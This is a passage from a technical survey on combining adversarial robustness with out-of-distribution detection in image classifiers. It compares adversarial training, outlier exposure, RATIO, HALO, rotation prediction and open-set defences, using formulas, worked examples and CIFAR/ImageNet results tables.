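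In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, most of the networks that are no more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 are adversarially trained, so each detector's results in that range mostly reflect the training budget. As accuracy declines, performance falls steeply for softmax confidence and for GEN, a score that uses all the softmax probabilities. It falls more gently for KNN, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest training images, and for fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Krumpl and colleagues plot these trends but don't report separate numbers for the adversarially trained networks.

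Zhu and colleagues' finding seems to contradict this, because softmax confidence was nearly always the best of the nine detectors, including KNN, on their adversarially trained networks. The difference in measures can explain much of the disagreement. DER99 rewards a detector for rejecting mislabelled images of known classes, which softmax confidence does well. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, it separated correct from mislabelled ID images with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN. GRAM, which compares patterns of activation across many layers of the network, scored 50.0%, no better than chance. But GRAM separated OOD images from both correct and mislabelled ID images with an AUROC of 89.7% in each case.

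A detector like GRAM is hardly affected by the extra mislabelled images that come with adversarial training, so it should lose less of its ability to reject teapots. But it will also accept most of the cats that the classifier labels as dogs, so it isn't clearly the better choice for unified robustness.

AUROC rises with accuracy in all four categories of OOD image that Krumpl and colleagues tested: images close to the known classes, more distant photographs, digits and clothing, and synthetic patterns. AUROC differs least between networks on the closest images, which are hard for every detector, and most on the digits, clothing and synthetic patterns. This agrees with the results on CIFAR-10, where ODIN's worst losses were on noise.

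Krumpl and colleagues analysed the sources of variation across all their AUROC results. The category of OOD image explained 34% of the variation. The combination of network and detector explained 21%, more than the network (10%) or the detector (7%) did separately. Several leading detectors, including ReAct and ASH, perform at or near their best on the ordinary ResNet-50, which Krumpl and colleagues take as a sign that researchers developed these methods around ordinary training. Some of the apparent harm from adversarial training may therefore come from using detectors that were not designed for adversarially trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each network, but this can only partly correct for the mismatch.

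### Overlapping features

Song and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes a network's features worse at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images. To illustrate this, they plotted the high-dimensional features from the last convolutional layer in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together. The CIFAR-10 images formed groups clearly apart from the OOD images in the ordinary network, but the two overlapped considerably in the adversarially trained one.

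The t-SNE plot suggests that the features overlap, but t-SNE can distort larger distances, and the overlap was not measured. The Mahalanobis detector gives better evidence because it works directly on the features. Its FPR95 on ImageNet photographs rose more than sixfold, as one would expect if the features overlapped. The detector stayed almost as good on digits and noise, so the overlap seems to affect mainly natural photographs.

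A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture. Suppose fine texture helps to tell a cat's fur from a teapot's glaze. A change of 8 per pixel value can imitate or erase that texture, so a network trained to classify attacked cats correctly depends more on coarser cues, such as a rounded outline, which a teapot also has. None of these studies tested this explanation by tracking which features a network stops using.

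The overlap is only partial. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 data, ATD's discriminator, using the features of a HAT network, reached an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.770 for HAT with softmax confidence. The comparison is confounded because ATD also learns from outliers. Still, the discriminator could not have reached that score unless the adversarially trained features held some information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

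### Compressed margins and lower confidence

Krumpl and colleagues write that adversarial training compresses logit margins, the differences between the largest logit and the others. A classifier with two classes and a single layer of weights $w$ shows why it should. Let $m$ be the margin by which the correct class leads on a clean image. An attacker with a per-pixel budget ε can reduce it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The two training losses are then

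$$\text{ordinary: }\log\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad \text{adversarial: }\log\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

For example, three images with margins of 6, 3 and 1 have a total ordinary loss of 0.36. Doubling all the weights doubles the margins and cuts the loss to 0.13, so ordinary training keeps increasing the weights and the confidence. If an attacker can remove 2 from each margin, the margins become 4, 1 and −1, and the total loss is 1.64. Doubling the weights also doubles the attacker's effect, so the margins become 8, 2 and −2, and the loss rises to 2.25. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights and lower confidence whenever the attacker can make some margins negative.

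Smaller margins alone don't worsen OOD detection. If every logit were halved, images would keep the same ranking by top logit, so AUROC and FPR95 for that score would not change. Detection gets worse if scores fall more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so that the two sets of scores overlap more.

This could happen because adversarial training can also lower the detector's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of clean ID images have a confidence above 0.70 in an ordinary network. The detector then rejects a teapot with a confidence of 0.60. After adversarial training, the teapot's confidence falls to 0.45. If the confidence of the hardest cats and ships has fallen further, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images might now be 0.30, and the detector would accept the teapot. ODIN's result on noise must have a similar explanation, because an FPR95 of 99.9% means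 that nearly every noise image scored above the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

Krumpl and colleagues did measure compression, but their analysis included no adversarially trained network, so it applies to adversarial training only by analogy. They compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions trained with MixUp (blending pairs of images), CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) and TorchVision 2, which includes both. In that order, the features became more compressed, the range of top logits narrowed, and the overlap between ImageNet and OOD photographs of plants grew. FPR95 for the largest logit rose from 30.6% in the ordinary network to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2.

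Their calibration figures come closer to a direct test. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. This gap is 3.5% for the control, falls to 1.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, then rises to 12.7% at a budget of 5. Adversarially trained networks with larger errors tend to have lower AUROC, though the correlation is modest (−0.33), and the other groups of networks show little or no such relation. Networks trained at large budgets are evidently miscalibrated, but this measure does not show whether their confidence is too low or too high. Comparing confidence on ID and OOD images at each budget would show which, but none of the three studies publishes that comparison for adversarially trained networks.

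### Is the trade-off necessary?

In principle, a classifier can withstand adversarial inputs and still reject clean unfamiliar ones. Natural photographs lie far enough apart at ε = 8/255 for a perfect rule to exist, one that labels every image within ε of a known cat "cat", does the same for the other classes, and rejects everything else. Any obstacle would lie in learning such a rule from a limited set of examples.

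*HALO* (2025), a paper on robust OOD detection, includes a two-dimensional example in which a network learns to withstand attacks and still reject clean outliers. With ordinary training on known classes and outliers, the network classifies and rejects every clean point correctly, but small attacks push some points across the classification and rejection boundaries. Securing both boundaries requires training on attacked versions of both the known points and the outliers. The network then classifies and rejects correctly under every allowed change, including no change at all, so it also rejects every clean outlier.

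Results on real images also suggest that the effect depends on the training recipe. For example, rotation prediction helped with both PGD attacks and clean OOD images in the results that Karunanayake and colleagues collected. The 14 networks that Krumpl and colleagues trained with a nonzero attack budget all used one family of methods, which attacks labelled images and does not train the network to recognise anything as unfamiliar. Their decline in OOD detection at larger budgets is strong evidence about that recipe on ResNet-50, but much weaker evidence about adversarial training in general.

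The two-dimensional example is easier than photographs because its outliers occupy a small region and the network trains on points from all of it. No collection of images covers everything that is neither a cat nor a ship, so a network may learn a safe boundary around the outliers it has seen and still accept a picture of a teapot.

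## Can training on outlier images give one network both abilities?

Training on outlier images can largely give one network both abilities, at least for small images. Outlier exposure adds examples of images that the network should be unsure about, which ordinary adversarial training lacks. In the most direct comparison, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding outliers to adversarial training raised the AUROC on clean OOD images from 76% to 92%, while robust accuracy stayed just under 48%.

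### Two losses, one network

The simplest objective for unified robustness adds the two losses together:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(u,p(x))\big],\qquad H(u,p)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

This is ALOE's objective without the attack on the outliers, which unified robustness does not require. As before, $u$ is the uniform distribution over classes.

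One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ID images with their labels and a batch of outliers, which need no labels.
2. Run PGD on the ID images and leave the outliers as they are.
3. Pass both batches through the network and compute the average loss on each.
4. Add the first loss to λ times the second, and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a teapot logits of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The outlier term is the average of their negative logarithms, (0.41 + 1.41 + 2.41)/3 = 1.41. Its minimum is log 3, or about 1.10, when all three classes are equally likely.

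The gradient for each logit is that class's share minus one third, so here it is +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Training changes the weights, not the logits directly, but a step of size 1 on the logits would move them to 1.67, 1.09 and 0.24, and the shares to 56%, 31% and 13%. The outlier term penalizes confident predictions on outliers most. If the network had been 99% sure of the first class, with logits of 6, 1 and 0, the term would have been 3.68.

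### What λ trades

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, interpret λ as a ratio: how many OOD images the network will meet in use for every ID image. It matters most for images that could come from either set. Leaving the attack aside, the output that minimises the loss on an image $x$ is

$$p_k(x)=\frac{d_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(k\mid x)+\lambda\,d_{\text{aux}}(x)/K}{d_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,d_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

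where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{aux}}$ are the densities of the two sets at $x$, and $P(k\mid x)$ is the chance that an ID image like $x$ belongs to class $k$. Take an obvious cat that is equally likely under both densities, and ten classes. With λ = 1 the best confidence for "cat" is 55%, and with λ = 3 it is about 33%. A larger λ thus lowers the scores of teapots, but also those of cats that resemble the outliers.

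*HALO* confirms the trade-off with its own version of λ. Larger values raised AUROC with and without attacks, but slightly lowered clean and robust accuracy.

Training on outliers also makes the network underconfident on known classes. On a newer set of CIFAR-10 test images, Augustin and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 25 percentage points in networks trained with outliers, compared with 2 to 4 points in networks trained adversarially without them. Dividing the logits by about 0.4 closed most of the gap and hardly affected AUROC. But an operator who kept a confidence threshold of 0.8 from an older network would reject many images of known classes, so each new network needs its own threshold.

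### Which images should the attacker alter in training?

A two-dimensional example in *HALO* separates the effects of attacking the known classes from those of attacking the outliers. Each of two known classes fills a square with sides of 3 units, and outliers fill two more squares, at least 4 units from either class. An attacker may move a point by up to 1.5 units in each direction. The regions an attacker can reach from the two known classes just touch, so the classifier has no room for error between them.

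A team at the University of Melbourne trained a small network four times, each time with outlier exposure, on 1,000 points from each of the two classes and 1,000 outliers. They rejected any point whose highest class probability was below 0.9.

| Attacked during training | Altered ID points | Altered outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | some cross a boundary | some get accepted |
| ID points only | correct label | some get accepted |
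| Outliers only | some cross a boundary | rejected |
| Both | correct label | rejected |

The network in the second row is enough for unified robustness. It was trained on clean outliers and adversarially altered images from the known classes. Its remaining errors are on altered outliers, which unified robustness does not require it to reject.

### A forerunner without adversarial training

An earlier idea was that training on outliers might provide robustness by itself. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to put outliers in an extra "dustbin" class, without showing it any attacked images. For CIFAR-10, the outliers were CIFAR-100 images from groups of classes unlike those in CIFAR-10. The network sent 95.4% of held-out images from the same source to the dustbin, and its clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to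 88.6%.

Training on outliers reduced the network's share of wrong labels from 47.6% to 24.5% on images that a one-step attack had altered to fool a different network. The share of correct labels also fell, from 52.4% to 45.0%, and the network rejected the remaining 30.5% of images. The outliers therefore made the result worse under the repaired condition, which counts a rejected cat image as a failure.

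Abbasi and Gagné still fooled the network on 49.3% of CIFAR-10 images when they attacked it directly with just two steps. Under stronger attacks, Augustin and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 for plain outlier exposure, the same as for an ordinary network, so the adversarial term in the objective is essential for robustness.

### RATIO: higher scores on both

Augustin and colleagues proposed RATIO, which attacks both ID images and outliers during training. They limited the ℓ2 norm of each change to 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images and 1 for outliers. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR image shifts each pixel value by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web.

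The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and AUROC on clean OOD images, averaged over six test sets. All figures are percentages.

| Training (ID budget) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 81.4 | 0.0 | 91.9 |
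| Adversarial (0.25) | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 75.8 | 37.3 | 79.4 |
| Adversarial (0.5) | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 43.2 | 75.6 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 86.9 |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 87.0 |

RATIO has higher robust accuracy and AUROC than adversarial training at each budget on both datasets. It rejects clean OOD images slightly better than the ordinary network, but not as well as plain outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, RATIO with a budget of 0.25 is as robust as adversarial training with 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher.

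These budgets are mild. When Augustin and colleagues raised the attack to 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.7% for RATIO trained with a budget of 0.5, and 30.6% for adversarial training with the same budget. They also chose when to stop each training run by its robust accuracy on the test set, under a weaker attack, which may have inflated the results. The effect is probably larger for plain adversarial training, since its robustness tends to decline late in training, whereas RATIO's peaked at the end.

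Augustin and colleagues also tested a second adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which other researchers had trained with the same budget of 0.5. It had the same clean accuracy as their own, 90.8%, but its AUROC was 81.8%, about 7 points lower. Augustin and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images). This suggests that augmentation, like training on outliers, can recover some of the lost rejection.

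### Why outliers can raise robust accuracy

Training on outlier images can, surprisingly, help a network classify adversarially altered images of known classes. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation. In its simplified model, a classifier uses one robust feature and many non-robust ones. The robust feature might be a cat's outline, which small changes cannot alter much. The non-robust features might be faint textures that correlate with the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Outlier images share these textures but not the outline.

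Training the classifier to be unsure about attacked outliers shrinks the weights at different speeds. The gradients are approximately

$$\text{robust weight: }\frac{a}{2},\qquad \text{each non-robust weight: }\frac{c+a}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the non-robust features go with the label, and $a$ how far the attack can shift a feature. With $c=2$ and $a=0.5$, the gradients are 0.25 and 1.25, so the non-robust weights shrink five times as fast. The attacked ID images meanwhile keep the robust weight from vanishing. Setting $a$ to zero describes clean outliers, which in this model still reduce the non-robust weights and leave the robust one alone.

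The adversarial version of Lee and colleagues' method attacks the outliers too, and they call RATIO "practically identical" to it. In their tests, each batch was half in-distribution images and half outliers, and the networks trained without outliers used batches of the same total size. Under AutoAttack with a budget of about 8/255, adding outliers to ordinary adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 48.3% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, from 22.8% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 48.3% to 53.8% on ten ImageNet classes. The gain on CIFAR-10 looks much larger under plain PGD, from 49.9% to 56.8%, which is another reason to require AutoAttack, the stronger test.

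Training on outliers as odd as house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* or photographs of fashion products still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD attack by about 3 points in each case, although clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

Lee and colleagues report no AUROC or other measure of rejection in their main results. Given RATIO's results, their networks probably also reject better when the outliers are varied photographs, but the same inference does not hold for every outlier set. A network trained with cartoons as outliers could learn to ignore fragile textures and still confidently classify a photographed teapot as a ship.

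### HALO: the same idea at the usual budget

HALO builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. TRADES trains the network to label the clean image correctly and penalises any difference between its outputs on the clean and attacked versions. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero only if the two outputs are the same. If a clean cat image gets shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and its attacked version gets 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is 0.39.

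With λ for the weight of the outlier part, HALO's loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}&\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)-\gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)\Big]\\+\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{aux}}}&\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,u\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The default weights are λ = 2, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. The third term in the first line comes from HAT. It doubles the attack's perturbation and trains the network to give the resulting image the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary network gives the image under the original attack. This stops the network from keeping the same label under perturbations far larger than the budget, which would reduce clean accuracy.

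The first term in the second line serves as outlier exposure. It differs slightly from the cross-entropy in the direct objective because it can never exceed log $K$. For the teapot that the network was 99% sure about, HALO's term is 1.04, close to its maximum of 1.10, whereas the cross-entropy was 3.68. The last term is computed on adversarially perturbed outliers, which unified robustness does not cover, so removing it would give a loss for unified robustness.

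The Melbourne team trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. The next table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the AUROCs are also averaged over six OOD test sets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, ID images altered | AUROC, both altered |
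|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 57.6 | 46.3 |
| HALO without the HAT term | 83.4 | 47.1 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 58.8 |
| HAT | 83.6 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 58.2 | 43.7 |
| HALO | 84.2 | 47.6 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 60.4 |

The first two rows use the same β, as do the last two, so the main difference within each pair is the outliers. The outliers raised clean AUROC by 18 points in the first pair and 16 in the second. Robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points in the first pair and did not change measurably in the second. The gain was smaller with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, where clean AUROC was 77.2% for HALO and 69.7% for HAT. Both networks had a robust accuracy of about 23%.

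The column with altered ID images comes closest to the repaired condition, since the OOD images stay clean while the attacker tries to get ID images rejected. HALO does far better there than HAT, but at 77.6%, an altered ID image still scores below a clean OOD image in more than one pair out of five. The results do not include the share of attacked images that the network both accepts and labels correctly, but it can be no higher than the robust accuracy of 47.6%.

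*HALO* also compares its rejection with that of earlier methods. Averaged over the same six test sets, its AUROCs for one CIFAR-10 network of each kind are:

| Method | No attack | ID images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
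| Shao and colleagues' defence | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Of these methods, ALOE is the closest to the direct objective, differing only in that it also attacks the outliers. It rejects clean OOD images only 4.5 points better than TRADES, which trains without outliers, and 14.6 points worse than HALO. One likely reason is that ALOE trains only on attacked images, whereas HALO also has terms for clean ID images and clean outliers. If so, the direct objective might reject clean OOD images better than ALOE does, because its outliers are clean. The comparison cannot establish this, since the methods also differ in other ways. The paper also gives no robust accuracy for ALOE, ATD or the defence by Shao and colleagues.

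The benefit of outliers shrinks on harder data. With Tiny ImageNet as the known dataset and a budget of 2/255, HALO's clean AUROC was 60.9% on both CIFAR datasets, about the same as TRADES. By contrast, a HALO network trained on German traffic signs distinguished them from textures with an AUROC of 99.8%, or 98.3% when the attacker altered the signs at 8/255. TRADES scored 93.8% and 82.7% on the same tests.

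### Does the network learn only the outliers it saw?

The main objection to these results is that they might depend on test images that resemble the training outliers. There are grounds for this concern in HALO's tests of plain outlier exposure with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset. The method reached an AUROC of 99.98% on Tiny ImageNet, which, like the training outliers, comes from ImageNet, but only 73.6% on CIFAR-10.

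The content of the photographs can't easily explain such a large gap. The network may well have learned to recognise some trace that shrinking leaves in ImageNet photographs. HALO's gap was much smaller, with 80.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 68.2% on CIFAR-10. An attacker can add or erase faint traces within the budget, so adversarial training probably makes the network rely on them less.

HALO also improves detection on test sets quite unlike the outliers it was trained on. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, its clean AUROC exceeded that of TRADES by 14 points on Tiny ImageNet. The lead was also 14 points on house numbers, 22 on textures and 41 on handwritten digits, where TRADES was close to chance.

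RATIO's results are more mixed. The table compares adversarial training and RATIO on clean AUROC, with an ID budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for CIFAR-100.

| OOD test images | CIFAR-10 as known | CIFAR-100 as known |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.5 → 96.5 | 81.0 → 84.5 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 85.3 → 90.8 | 76.0 → 73.2 |
| Classrooms | 90.7 → 98.0 | 80.4 → 91.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.9 → 90.5 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
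| Smoothed noise | 94.9 → 97.8 | 82.3 → 91.1 |
| Uniform noise | 83.2 → 99.9 | 78.7 → 99.6 |

For CIFAR-10, outliers improved rejection on every test set. For CIFAR-100, two thirds of the average gain came from better rejection of the two kinds of noise, and rejection of CIFAR-10 photographs became worse. CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to reject because the two datasets contain similar animals and vehicles. The outliers may have made this harder, because 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that includes CIFAR-10, is so large that it must also contain many of CIFAR-100's classes. Some outliers could therefore have trained the network to give low confidence to classes it was supposed to recognise.

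A test on larger images also shows the influence of the outlier set. Augustin and colleagues trained RATIO on nine broad groups of ImageNet animals, with the rest of ImageNet as outliers. At the larger of two budgets, its clean AUROC was between 98% and 100% for food, aircraft and cars, but 91.3% for flowers. The rest of ImageNet includes plenty of food and vehicles but very few flowers. RATIO still did better on flowers than adversarial training without outliers, which reached only 79.8%, so the network had learned something that applies beyond the kinds of object in its training images.

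The simplest form of the objection is therefore too strong, since training on outliers helps with many kinds of images the network never saw. It helps least with images that look like the known classes, which are also the easiest to misjudge. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unknown one, HALO has a false-positive rate of 57% at a true-positive rate of 95%, meaning that it misjudges 57% of one dataset when it gets 95% of the other right.

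### Does attacking the outliers harm clean rejection?

HALO, RATIO and the adversarial version of Lee and colleagues' method all attack the outlier images during training. This seems to have a small effect on clean rejection, which improves in some cases and worsens in others. When Chen and colleagues attacked the outliers at 1/255, clean rejection improved on CIFAR-10 and got slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

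Augustin and colleagues also compare outlier exposure with ACET, which attacks the outliers but not the ID images. With house numbers as the known dataset, attacking the outliers raised the average clean AUROC from 99.6% to 99.8%. With the ImageNet animals, it lowered AUROC from 96.2% to 94.1% on flowers and by about one point on food and aircraft, and made no difference on cars. In both cases, the outlier attack budget would change each pixel value by about 4.6 if spread evenly. None of these comparisons covers training that attacks ID images at 8/255, where attacking the outliers might lower clean AUROC more.

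Training on attacked outliers can also improve robustness to adversarial in-distribution (ID) inputs. ACET, which doesn't train on attacked ID images, reached 52.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while outlier exposure had 0%. On the ImageNet animals, ACET reached only 6.2%, though under a larger attack.

The clearest drawback is the added computing time. With seven PGD steps, each ID image needs eight passes through the network. Adding an equal number of clean outliers, with one pass each, increases the computation by an eighth. RATIO runs 20 to 40 attack steps on every CIFAR outlier, which multiplies the computation by roughly four to six. Augustin and colleagues needed that many steps because the attack budget for outliers was larger and training could fail when the attacks were weak. ACET alone was too unstable for them to train on CIFAR-100, but RATIO, which also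 attacks the ID images, trained without trouble.

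## Can a network learn both without seeing outliers?

Training on outliers requires a large set of images that contains none of the known classes, which is hard to guarantee when those classes are as common as cats and trucks. Other methods train only on the known classes, or add images that the network isn't trained to reject. Several of these methods improve robust accuracy or OOD rejection, but the studies rarely measured both on the same trained network.

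| Method | Labels tested under attack | Rejection of clean OOD images tested | Both results from one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | yes, at 8/255 | yes | no |
| Open-set adversarial defence | yes | no, only attacked OOD images | yes |
| Sharpness-aware geometric defence | not in the main results | yes | – |
| Adversarial pre-training | yes, at 8/255 | yes | no |
| PixMix | yes, at 2/255 | yes | not stated in the survey |
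| RegMixup | no | yes | – |
| Hard-sample removal | yes, at 8/255 | no | – |

On CIFAR-10, using outliers raised HALO's clean AUROC 16 points above HAT's at the same robust accuracy. A method without outliers would have to match much of that gain to make them unnecessary.

### Predicting how far an image has been turned

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks to predict an image's rotation as well as its class, so that they would have to use shape. A network can recognise a zebra by its stripes, but the stripes alone aren't enough to determine whether the zebra is upside down. Predicting rotation is a form of self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself. A program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the right answer is the angle it used, so nobody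 has to label the rotations.

The network predicts the angle with a rotation head, an extra layer with four outputs. The head uses the same features as the layer that predicts the class, so training the head also changes the features available for classification. The loss for adversarial training is

$$-\log p_y(x')+\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r}\big[-\log q_r(R_r(x'))\big]$$

where $x'$ is the image after PGD, $R_r$ turns it by the angle $r$, and $q_r$ is the probability that the head gives to the right angle. The weight λ is 0.5. Suppose the network gives the right class 67% and the right angles 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The class part is 0.40, the four rotation losses average 0.30, and the total is 0.55.

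On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was the same after 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and a gradient-free attack did not break the defence. PGD attacked both the classification and rotation losses during training, but only the classification loss during testing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the rotation loss in training was optional, and that most of the benefit came from the rotation task itself.

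The benefit was much smaller with TRADES, a better defence, where adding rotation prediction raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points. These tests also predate AutoAttack, and rotation prediction might lose some of its advantage under that attack, as training on outliers did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

The OOD results come from a different network. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on clean images, with the loss

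$$-\log p_y(x)+\sum_{r}\big[-\log q_r(R_r(x))\big]$$

This loss does not use PGD, and it weights each rotation eight times as heavily as the adversarial version does. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues lists the robust accuracy of 50.4% beside an AUROC of 96.2%, but no network in the study achieved both. An ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of 0% at this budget, and there is little reason to expect much more from a network trained with rotation prediction but without PGD.

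The OOD score uses both outputs of the network:

$$s(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,p(x)\big)-\frac14\sum_{r}\big[-\log q_r(R_r(x))\big]$$

The first part measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform, so it is high for a confident prediction. The second part is the average rotation loss, which should be low for familiar objects. The paper prints a plus sign between the two parts, which is probably a misprint, because a confident class prediction and a large rotation loss would then both raise the score.

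Suppose a network with three classes assigns 99% probability to its top class for both a cat image and a teapot image, with logits of 6, 1 and 0. The first part of the score is 2.58 for both images, so the class probabilities cannot separate them. If the rotation head gives the correct angle 90% probability for every rotation of the cat but only 50% for the teapot, the rotation losses are 0.11 and 0.69. Subtracting these losses gives the cat a score of 2.47 and the teapot 1.89.

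With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, the average AUROC rose from 91.4% for an ordinary network with softmax confidence to 96.2%. AUROC improved on all eight test sets, including house numbers (91.9% to 98.9%) and textures (87.9% to 97.4%). It improved least on noise, where the baseline was already high, and on CIFAR-100 (87.2% to 90.9%). Near-OOD images thus remained the hardest to reject, as they did for networks trained on outliers.

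In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues compared rotation prediction directly with outlier exposure. They trained networks on a single class of CIFAR-10 and used the other nine classes as unknowns. Predicting rotations and small shifts gave an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained to separate the class from outliers. Using both methods gave 95.6%. The self-supervised task can therefore improve rejection more than outliers can, at least when there is only one known class. The experiment does not measure robust accuracy, because these networks do not classify known images.

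A next test is to apply the rotation score to the adversarially trained network. An attacker could then target the rotation head, because spoiling its predictions lowers a cat image's score even if the label stays correct. Training with PGD on both losses should offer some protection. The score also takes more computation than softmax confidence, since the network must process four rotated copies of each image.

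### Open-set adversarial defence

Shao and colleagues' 2020 defence combines rotation prediction with adversarial training and a rejection step in one network. The rotation head trains on images that PGD has altered to make it predict the wrong angle. The decoder has to recover the clean image from the features of the attacked one, which pushes the encoder to drop the attacker's changes and keep details that classification alone does not require. These details may help to identify unknown classes.

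The encoder also contains denoising layers. An attack that is barely visible in the pixels can cause strong, scattered activity in a network's features. A denoising layer smooths this out by replacing the feature at each location with a weighted average over the whole image:

$$g_i=\frac{\sum_j f(m_i,m_j)\,m_j}{\sum_j f(m_i,m_j)}$$

Here $m_j$ is the feature at location $j$, and the weight $f(m_i,m_j)$ is large when the two features are similar. Suppose three locations have features of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and their weights for the first location are 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer replaces the first feature, 1.0, with the weighted average, 0.88. An isolated spike caused by an attack would shrink, while a pattern that recurs across the image would mostly survive.

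Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, made two changes. The new denoising layers multiply the features by learned weights, first for each channel (roughly, each kind of feature) and then for each location. The second change is a peer, an ordinary network that learns to classify the clean version of each image. While it does so, the main network classifies the attacked version, and an extra loss pulls their predictions together:

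$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{peer}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{main}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

The peer's loss swaps the two predictions. TRADES uses a similar term, but it compares a single network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an input.

The next table gives results under five steps of PGD. Each cell shows accuracy on known classes, then AUROC for separating known from unknown classes, both in per cent. All three methods use an OpenMax layer to reject inputs.

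| Known classes | Adversarial training | 2020 defence | 2022 defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | 72.5 / 68.8 | 74.2 / 70.7 | 76.3 / 74.4 |
| 6 of the house-number digits | 75.8 / 65.3 | 78.0 / 71.6 | 81.1 / 74.5 |
| 20 of Tiny ImageNet | 40.4 / 56.6 | 41.6 / 58.3 | 43.8 / 59.9 |
| 100 of ImageNet | 33.3 / 54.1 | – | 38.4 / 57.0 |

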